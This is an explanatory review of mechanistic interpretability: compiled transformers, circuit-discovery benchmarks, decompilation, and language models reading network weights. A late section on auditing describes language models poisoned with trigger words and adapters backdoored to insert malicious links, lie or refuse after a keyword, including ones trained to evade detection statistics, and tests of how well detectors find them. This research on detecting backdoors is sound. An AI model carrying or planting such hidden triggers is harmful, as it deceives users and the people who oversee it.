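|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
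| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and lists every value each variable can take. It translates each operation into neurons or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts, and arranges the parts in layers so that each operation comes after those it depends on. It gives each variable its own place in the list of numbers that the transformer keeps for each position, then writes out the weight matrices.

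In this example, the list has 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. A layer of neurons works as a lookup table and writes 1 in the is_x place wherever the token is "x". The head's query-key product then gives a match score of 100 to every selected position and 0 to the others. A special token at the start of the input scores 50, so the head attends to it only if the program selects nothing else. At the token "a", the first two positions score 100, and each receives the proportion

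e¹⁰⁰ / (2e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + 2) ≈ 1/2

The head's output-value product copies is_x into the dimension that holds the fraction, which gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. The finished network has four layers because Tracr alternates attention layers with MLP layers and always starts with attention. The first and last layers do nothing.

Another compiled program sorts numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one. In the list 3, 1, 2, two numbers are smaller than 3. An attention head can't count them directly, so it divides its attention equally among those two numbers and the start token, which receives 1/3. The next neurons calculate 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2, and a second head moves the 3 to position 2, counting from 0. The intermediate counts (2, 0, 1) would distinguish this algorithm from insertion sort and merge sort.

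### How circuit discovery works

Compiled networks offer a way to check circuit discovery, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* breaks down into three steps.

Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it, a contrasting set that does not, and a way to measure it. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the contrasting input, the first year ends in 01, so almost any two-digit number would be a correct completion. Researchers measure the behaviour as the probability of numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest.

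Researchers then decide which parts of the network to treat as units, such as whole attention heads or single neurons, and draw a graph of the connections between them.

The last step is activation patching, in which researchers replace internal values one at a time, usually with values from the contrasting inputs (interchange interventions), and remove those whose replacement makes little difference to the output.

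Suppose the compiled counting network's original input is "x a c x" and the contrasting input is "a x c a". Replacing the output of the is_x neurons changes the four answers from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, while replacing the output of the idle first layer changes nothing. The two middle answers depend on is_x but stay the same, so a badly chosen contrasting input can make an essential part seem unnecessary. Replacing position information also has no effect, even though the head can't work without it, because both inputs have positions 0 to 3. For the compiled networks, the researchers therefore randomised the positions in the contrasting inputs.

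### ACDC

The paper's main contribution is an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates the patching. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it tests the incoming connections one at a time, replacing what arrives through the connection with the value from the contrasting input. It then compares the network's output probabilities with the original ones using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it restores the connection.

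On the task about years, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections included all five types of component in their circuit.

ACDC did less well on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". At one threshold, ACDC found nine heads, all of them among the 26 in a circuit that researchers had earlier identified by hand. It missed heads that make the right answer less likely. These appeared only at a much lower threshold, together with many heads that the earlier work had not reported. Nobody could tell whether ACDC had included those extra heads by mistake or the earlier researchers had missed them.

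The true connections in a compiled network are known, so the researchers could vary the threshold and score how well each method separated those connections from the rest. A score of 1 means perfect separation. Random guessing would normally score about 0.5, but the researchers filled gaps between thresholds pessimistically, so scores could fall lower. They also tested subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, and head importance, which ranks components by their estimated effect.

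| Compiled program | Replacement values | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | Contrasting input | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Fraction of "x" | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reversing a list | Contrasting input | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reversing a list | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it used activations from contrasting inputs. In GPT-2 small, contrasting inputs worked better. On indirect object identification, ACDC scored 0.869 with them and 0.539 with zeros, measured against the hand-made circuit. A researcher studying an unfamiliar network wouldn't know which setting would be more accurate.

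Even a perfect result is only a set of parts and connections. For the counting network, it contains ten connections, which show that token information passes through a layer of neurons to one attention head, which also reads positions. They don't show that the neurons test for "x" or that the head calculates an average. The paper leaves researchers to propose and test those functions. A network may also contain more than one circuit that passes the tests.

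### More realistic networks with known circuits

A method that works on compiled weights may fail on trained ones. Most of the weights in a compiled network are exactly zero, and each variable is stored separately, whereas trained networks mix many variables. The zeros probably explain ACDC's perfect scores, since replacing an unused component's output with zero changes nothing if the output is already zero. Lindner and colleagues themselves call such tests a "minimum bar".

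The researchers tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the list of numbers at each position. The counting network worked as well with 6 numbers as with 14. In the sorting network, compression changed part of the known answer. The network was still almost perfectly accurate, but its internal values no longer matched the original's. It seemed to store each target position as a single number, while the original had a separate place for every possible position.

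Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to follow a known program internally. They assigned each part of the program to a head or a layer of neurons. During training, they made the same interchange intervention on the compiled network and the new one, and adjusted the new network's weights until both gave the same output. They also replaced the values of the new network's unassigned parts and penalised any change in its output. Without this penalty, those parts did some of the calculation.

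InterpBench has 86 networks, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Their weights look much more like those of trained networks than the weights of compiled networks do. For a counting program, the KL divergence from the weight distribution of an ordinary trained network was 6.87 for the compiled version and 0.16 for the InterpBench version.

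Parts of a network outside the known circuit can still affect its output. In the InterpBench counting network, Gupta and colleagues replaced every part outside the circuit with its average value. None of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Training had made the outside parts irrelevant under interchange interventions, but not under every kind of replacement.

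On the 16 test networks, ACDC performed clearly better than subnetwork probing of components, although earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of attribution patching with integrated gradients, which is much faster.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a replacement from the slope of the output, without carrying out each replacement. Suppose the output is ReLU(z) and the replacement changes z from −1 to 3. The output rises by 3, but the slope at −1 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients average the slope at several points between −1 and 3. At −0.6, 0.2, 1, 1.8 and 2.6, the slopes are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.8, and multiplying it by the change in z, which is 4, gives an estimate of 3.2. In the InterpBench tests, plain attribution patching performed poorly.

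### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on language models. The benchmark covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, using four language models and an InterpBench-style network with a known circuit.

For the language models, they measured how much of a behaviour each circuit preserves:

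faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the score of the original input's answer relative to that of the contrasting input's answer, and "nothing" means the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, faithfulness is 0.75. The researchers calculated faithfulness for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. They took the area between the curve of these values and 1, so a score of 0 is best.

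These are some of their results, all using replacements from contrasting inputs:

| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2, names (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5, names (0 is best) | Llama-3.1, hard science questions (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
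| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients applied to the inputs did best on average across the language models. Exact patching did worse than random ranking on the known circuit, although it measures what the other methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this was because it was so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time. If two parts can substitute for each other, removing only one does no harm, so both look unimportant.

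Several methods found circuits that behaved almost exactly like GPT-2. In a network whose circuit was already known, the best score for identifying the circuit's connections was 0.81. The figures aren't directly comparable because the networks differ, but they suggest that preserving a behaviour is easier than finding the connections that produce it.

Another part of the benchmark is closer to recognizing a known algorithm. For addition, the candidate is the written method of carrying a one. If the model uses this method, some part of its activations should hold the carry. To test a suspected location, the researchers give the model 17 + 25, which has a carry, and replace the activations there with those from 30 + 47, which has none. If that location holds the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

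The researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in the activations that best fit the candidate variable. In the best layer, Llama-3.1 gave the predicted answer 65% of the time and Gemma-2 gave it 35% of the time. On the easier science questions, the same method located a variable for the position of the correct choice with 84% and 88% accuracy. The poor result for the carry is compatible with Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence that Llama-3.1 adds by rotation, but the search might have missed an existing carry variable.

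Sparse autoencoders, a popular way to split activations into more readable features, did no better than individual neurons at locating these variables. Later entries to a public competition improved on some of the 2025 results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods helped find circuits, and nonlinear methods helped locate variables.

### Recovering the program from the weights

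Tracr can also supply training data for a decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a model to reconstruct each program from its compiled weights. They adapted the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, to take weight matrices as input and produce RASP code.

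On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's outputs were valid code. It reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. Some of the inexact outputs differed only trivially. For example, the decompiler wrote "x if x > 0 else 0" where the original had the absolute value of x, in a place where x could never be negative.

The test was easier than it sounds because the decompiler had probably been trained on many of the tested functions. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the dataset. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that trained weights are dense and unstructured, unlike Tracr's, and that a person may need several minutes to understand even a short RASP program. Researchers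 have since given similar tasks to general-purpose language models.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) recovered code from networks that had learned their tasks from examples. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and keep a list of numbers as memory. It produces a Python program without being given a list of candidate algorithms.

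MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly, then normalises its weights. Without normalisation, the program for adding the last five numbers contained constants such as 480 and −187, and its variables depended on each other in complicated ways. With normalisation, the program kept the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

The next step turns the continuous values in memory into whole numbers or bits. If a memory value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5:

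value = 1.5 × whole number + 0.2

It can then describe the network with a table of how each input changes the memory and search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the memory formed four tight clusters, which stood for the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. If c and d are the next two input bits, the extracted program calculates

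new output bit = carry ⊕ c ⊕ d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the ripple-carry adder, the pencil-and-paper method of addition, done in binary. A network that reads one pair of bits at a time has to store whether to carry, whereas the trained adder described earlier took in all the bits at once and had no such carries. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the extracted program is correct for binary numbers of any length, although they had to do part of the proof by hand.

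MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which received example inputs and outputs instead of a network, solved 30, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The researchers had already excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's failures came from extracting the program.

MIPS failed on all five tasks that involved adding numbers in bases 3 to 7. It handled running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. The researchers identified two main causes of failure. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and no simple formula could fit them. In other cases, the network used continuous quantities, and converting its memory into whole numbers destroyed the information. This happened with tasks that asked for the most frequent number so far.

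### Training networks to have smaller circuits

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

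They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. At the same level of task performance, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for closing a string had nine connections. One neuron became positive at any opening quotation mark, and another became positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value, and that value determined the closing mark.

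A circuit for closing nested lists in Python resembled the compiled counting program. One part detected opening brackets, and an attention head averaged its output over all the tokens so far. A second head responded only if the average was high enough to indicate a nested list. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that long lists would mislead the model. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

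They found this weakness because they had worked out what the circuit calculates, which the search for small circuits had not shown. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen the three circuits they examined because they looked simple.

The models also became worse at predicting text as the researchers forced more weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

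A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. To study an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with extra layers that translate between the two models' activations. Their results with this method are preliminary.

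## Language models that read network weights

Thurnherr and Riesen had to train their decompiler on half a million compiled programs. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model can work out what some small networks do without such training. They gave the weights to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and asked it in plain language what each network did. They also asked it to repair networks and write new ones.

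The post attracted a lot of attention and, within days, criticism. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the original post presented two techniques as one. In some experiments, Astra read the weights as text and could only think and reply. In others, it wrote Python programs that analysed the weights, and sometimes it could also run the network.

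| Task | Weights | Python | Could run the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 171,664 | No | No, but saw one recorded failure | 0% to 100% success |
| Write networks for three games | 20,486 | No | No | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
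| Find copying heads and name the training language | 7.2 million | Yes | No | Correct for all 3 models |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Yes | Up to 50 batches of games | Beat trained networks |
| Pick the more sycophantic of two language models | 270 million | Yes | No | 0 of 4 |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | On up to 16 texts | All 3 pairs |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Yes | Up to 50 batches of problems | 7.9% to 48.1% |

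The last result was the most widely discussed, but it has little to do with reading weights as text. The model often got stuck in loops, and Astra found an edit that stopped this. ZhiW (2026) shows in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. Maier (2026) adds in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the eight experiments rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers.

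### Games and the input layer

The networks in the first experiment play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell has five inputs, which show whether it contains the player, a moving object, a reward or an obstacle, and what was there in the previous frame. Takehi and colleagues included these input labels in their prompt. Each of the 500 inputs feeds 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to the first layer.

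*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) shows that a person can name most of the games too. For each input, Goedecke squared the 32 outgoing weights, added the squares and took the square root. This takes three lines of Python and gives five maps of the grid. The bottom row stands out in Breakout's map for the player because the paddle moves there, and Pac-Man's maps show the maze.

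The maps exist because training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input. If the paddle never enters a cell, the paddle input for that cell is always 0, so the 32 weights on that input stay at their small starting values. The first layer therefore records where each kind of object has been.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the layers and the values of the weights, so the models must have been using the weights' arrangement.

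Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games to test how much Astra could read beyond the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, where moles appear in nine holes and the player hits them by choosing "no action". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. Given an earlier network that used only six holes, it found exactly those six. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

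In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship and dodges the ship's bullets. Astra described the movement correctly but never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger each time. The third game is a shooter in which the player stays on the middle row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. In one of three runs, Astra inferred that these actions must do something other than move the player, because they had strong weights but the player never left its row. In the other two runs, Astra described the targets as things to catch.

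Astra still had to find these layouts in a long list of numbers, without a calculator. Eam and Skye (2026) suggest in *What Did Astra See?* that it has a general ability to see pictures in numbers. They gave it the colour values of a small image as plain text, without the image's width or height, and it guessed that the image was a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

Smaller models can do some of this. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got the open model Qwen3.8-27B to name games from network weights as well. Qwen3.8-27B was right in 50 of 132 attempts in Goworek and colleagues' larger test, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

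*Same Fix, Different Weights* tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks that play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout. Opus was right in 14 of 20 attempts, but never for Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it read the weights to find the most heavily weighted bytes, then matched them to memory addresses it recalled, such as the one that holds the ball's position. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no memory map that fitted them.

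### Copying heads

The third experiment is closest to a search for a known algorithm. Takehi and colleagues took three character-level transformers, trained on Python code, English and romaji (Japanese in Latin letters), removed the embeddings and the final layer, and gave Astra only the middle layers as arrays it could analyse in Python. Astra listed exactly the heads that copy earlier text and named the training language in both attempts for every model.

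*Same Fix, Different Weights* repeated this with Opus and newly trained networks. It determined the right answers by running the complete models on repeated random characters and measuring where each head attended. In each model, only one head scored above the chosen threshold. Opus was not allowed to run any layer, but it named that head in all 15 runs. It named no other head for the romaji model, while for the other two models it usually added heads from the same layer with much lower scores. In every run, each head it named scored higher than each head it left out.

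Opus did this by multiplying each head's query and key matrices, and its output and value matrices, and examining the products, as Elhage and colleagues had done. The prompt didn't suggest this method, which is good evidence that a language model can choose and apply a published signature by itself. However, Opus's success depended mostly on the signature, and it still missed the Python model's strongest head for attending to the previous token because it had wrongly concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

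It was much worse at identifying the training language. Its answer was "English" in all 15 runs, which was correct only for the English model.

### Answers from prior knowledge

Opus also relied on familiar examples when it had to name simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Same Fix, Different Weights* added unused inputs and outputs to four networks so that their shape wouldn't reveal the task. The padded shape happened to match LunarLander, a popular landing game, and Opus gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. A second padded shape happened to match a different benchmark, and Opus named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. It was right in all seven replies that mentioned unused inputs or padding and wrong in the other 21.

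In ten attempts, the language model never classified an untrained network as trained. Untrained weights are easy to recognize because standard software draws them from a fixed range. For a layer with eight inputs, PyTorch's default range is ±1/√8, or about ±0.354. Training usually moves some weights outside this range.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* found the same mixture of accurate calculation and familiar answers in image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus, which had no tools, worked out, for instance, that one network had stopped training after about three updates, because it saw running averages near 0.729. These averages start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at each update, so three updates leave 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value.

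Opus also correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs in ten classes, as the training data of two networks. The author then renumbered one network's outputs, moving the four vehicle classes to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus noticed that these four outputs belonged together, but it still assigned class names in CIFAR-10's usual order. It mistook "automobile" and "truck" for "deer" and "horse", and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

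Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus traced a greenish feature to output 4. This was correct, because the feature responds most to trees and output 4 means trees, but Opus called the output "frog". Although most of these tests were run only once, the errors all favour well-known datasets.

Networks that classify brain recordings (EEG) were harder still. *Mixed Signals* (Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza, 2026) tested whether three language models could choose a network's task from six candidates, such as telling open eyes from closed ones. Each network had only 2,730 weights. The best model, GLM-5.3, was right 33% of the time when it was also given the electrodes' names, compared with 17% by chance. But it scored 29% on control networks that had learned none of the tasks. Opus, another of the three models, usually recognised the dataset from the electrodes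 and then picked that dataset's best-known task.

Varam and colleagues also planted faults in these networks and told the models that something was wrong. Without running anything, Opus and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found a filter that was 20 times too strong and a constant that was too high by 3. They could not find a fault that swapped two outputs, which leaves every number looking normal.

### Turning a written network back into code

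Networks that a language model has written are much easier to read. Goworek and colleagues tested this with a network that Astra had written for Breakout in a single reply, without tools. They asked two agents, one running Opus 5.5 and one running Astra, to each translate the network into Python.

The agents worked separately. Each had the weights, the architecture, the rules and source code of the game, and a description of the inputs and outputs. They could analyse the weights with Python, but the instructions forbade running the network or any of its layers, or simulating the game. These limits were not technically enforced, but another agent later checked that none had been broken. Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

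Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, both averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. Both also describe the same mechanism. Two neurons detect the ball's direction. Four others compute the column where it will come down, allowing for rebounds from the walls, and the second layer sends the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. This mechanism matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the weights.

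Even when Goworek and colleagues withheld the source code and told the agents nothing about the game, both agents worked out that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid and again wrote programs that matched the network. The agents also decompiled weaker Breakout networks by three other models, including one network that scored a single point, and reproduced the networks' flaws.

The written network is easier to decompile partly because most of it is unused. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of its 32 first-layer neurons do anything. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, so a reader can't ignore most of them.

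The weights are also large enough to turn neurons into switches. Tanh, a common activation function, keeps every output between −1 and 1. With a weight of 200 and an input of 1, the output is 1 to many decimal places, and "if the ball is moving left" describes it exactly. With a weight of 0.08, the typical size in the trained network, the output is about 0.08 and can be interpreted only together with the outputs of many other neurons. Opus's own Breakout network uses weights of 3 for its decisions, which makes its neurons nearly switches, since tanh(3) is 0.995. That may be why its rules were exact for boards that can occur in the game but not for impossible ones.

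Most importantly, Astra had started from a program. Like Tracr, it assigned each neuron a calculation and then set the weights to match. This works badly when there is no short program to start from. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82% and ordinary training gives 97%. The perfect match on Breakout is therefore weak evidence about trained networks, and Goworek and colleagues did not repeat the test on one.

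### Strategies from game theory

Trained weights can be readable when the algorithm is very small. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) tested this with strategies for repeated games, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Some strategies were random, and others were well known, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and grim, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then always defects.

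Each strategy is a state machine, a short list of states with rules for moving between them. Crayton stored it in a recurrent network with 1,218 weights. A single neuron is enough for grim's memory:

new h = ReLU(old h + d)

where d is 1 if the opponent has just defected and 0 otherwise. Once h is above 0 it stays there, and the player defects whenever h is above 0.

Crayton produced the weights in three ways. He generated the plain version with a compiler. He disguised the second version by reordering the neurons, rescaling their weights and adding unused neurons. In the example, replacing d with 3d would change every value of h but none of the player's moves. He made the third by training a network on the strategy's moves.

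DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mid-sized open model, read the weights without tools and had to write down the state machine. Crayton compared each answer with the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves.

| Weights | Correct state machines |
|---|---|
| Plain | 16 of 18 |
| Disguised | 18 of 18 |
| Trained | 18 of 18 |

These figures cover the six machines that existed in all three versions. Training failed to reproduce the two largest machines exactly, so the trained networks cover only the simpler ones. Including the larger machines, the model succeeded in 62 of 66 attempts.

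In a separate task, the model had to give the network's move after each of the 15 possible histories of up to three rounds. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies. It also did this for networks with shuffled weights, which follow no known strategy, so it can't have been recalling the answers. Crayton concludes that the model simulates the network. If so, it works more like an emulator than a signature scanner, and disguising the weights without changing any output would not hide the algorithm from it.

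Simulation becomes impractical as networks grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. An easier method for networks as small as Crayton's is a simple search that can query the network, which recovered all eight machines it was tried on after 256 queries.

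Finding an error was harder than recovering the strategy. When Crayton changed one of a network's outputs, the model found the first wrong move in 5 of 18 replies and repaired the network in 4.

### Audits from weights alone

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might find hidden problems in a network without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this on two language models of 190 million parameters, one normal and one poisoned to write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra could open the weight files but could not run code.

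| Comparison | Astra's correct choices |
|---|---|
| Normal model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Normal model and one poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless and malicious adapters | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless and backdoored adapters | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. The malicious adapters made a model lie or run a scam. The backdoored adapters made it insert malicious links or refuse to help, but only after a keyword appeared. The last row gives results for two levels of reasoning effort.

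The second result, 7 correct choices out of 10, is compatible with chance, because guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Guessing would get 23 or more of 32 right about 1% of the time, but the 32 comparisons reused the same four adapters, so that result is still weak evidence of how Astra would do on other adapters.

Astra never identified a trigger or described what a poisoned or malicious model does. In all ten successful runs of the first comparison, it pointed to some rare tokens whose embeddings had changed in one model and looked untouched in the other, and mistook them for the trigger. The changes were a real trace of the poisoning, but Goworek and colleagues think that the tokens came from the gibberish, which the attack draws from the whole vocabulary. An auditor without a normal model for comparison might have missed this trace.

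In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Opus picked the sycophantic one of two language models in all six runs, without running either model. Astra had failed in all four of Takehi and colleagues' attempts. Both could analyse the weights in Python, but Opus also had the embeddings and the vocabulary.

### Weight Oracles

Researchers can instead train a model specifically to read weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the established field of training networks on other networks' weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about tiny transformers. Its input is a question in English and the transformer's weight matrices, with each row as a kind of token labelled with the matrix it comes from.

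Kabra and colleagues first taught a language model to calculate a transformer's output from its weights. When the model had to work through a whole layer of neurons at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%. It had found a shortcut. The layer adds its result to its input, so the model could use the input alone, which gives the right answer 45% of the time. Kabra and colleagues then had the model do only the matrix multiplications, one at a time, and used ordinary code for everything else. Accuracy rose to 99% on new transformers.

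For auditing, the researchers trained the model on 17 questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons or an unusually strong path through its attention layer. The training networks had harmless defects, and none had a backdoor. They then tested whether the model's answers revealed backdoors, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they scored two simple statistics.

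| Backdoor | Total size of weights | Attention statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to evade statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| The same as the first, but much weaker | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistic works well on one kind of backdoor and fails on the other three. The Weight Oracle's best accuracy is lower, but it works to some extent on all four kinds.

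The method also wrongly flags many clean networks. In a test with only the first kind of backdoor, it detected 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, an auditor who checked 10,000 would get 94 correct warnings and 1,980 false ones. The tested networks had only about 2,000 weights each, and Kabra and colleagues expect the method to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

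Like Astra, the Weight Oracle detects side effects of a backdoor without identifying what triggers it. The hash-based trigger described in the first section would be harder to detect. Kabra and colleagues cite 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues on cryptographic backdoors, which no efficient test can set off. Kabra and colleagues think detecting one would require an oracle that carries out parts of the network's calculation while it reads the weights.

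## What a match between a network and an algorithm proves

Anyone who compares a network with a known algorithm has to decide which differences matter. As the XOR networks in the first section showed, some changes to the weights leave the calculation unchanged, but networks with identical outputs can compute them in different ways.

### One calculation in many forms

In the counting network, each of the two hidden neurons has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. Suppose someone swaps the neurons, multiplies the incoming weights and bias of one by 4 and those of the other by 0.5, and divides each neuron's outgoing weight by that neuron's factor.

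| Network | First neuron: incoming weights, bias, outgoing weight | Second neuron: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, −1, −2 |
| Rewritten | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −4 | 4, 4, 0, 0.25 |

All eight numbers have changed. But on the input (1, 1), the new activations are 0.5 and 8, so the output is −4 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 8 = 0, as before. On (1, 0), they are 0 and 4, and the output is 1.

An analyst can reverse both changes. For each neuron, they divide the incoming weights and bias by the largest incoming weight and multiply the outgoing weight by the same number, which gives 1, 1, −1, −2 and 1, 1, 0, 1. Sorting the neurons by bias, largest first, then restores the original row. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise normalises scale and order before comparing networks. Trying every order would be infeasible, since the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues'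 network have about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders.

Sorting the neurons works if the two files contain the same numbers after normalisation. If the numbers differ slightly, sorting may put similar neurons in a different order, so it is safer to pair each neuron with its closest counterpart. The right normalisation depends on the activation function. Tanh doesn't allow rescaling, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so an analyst has to allow for reversed signs.

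Some ReLU networks have further equivalents. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Outgoing weights of 1 and 2 give 3·ReLU(z) in total, and so do 5 and −2. Rescaling can't turn one pair into the other because it never changes a weight's sign. In either case, an analyst can merge the two neurons into one with an outgoing weight of 3.

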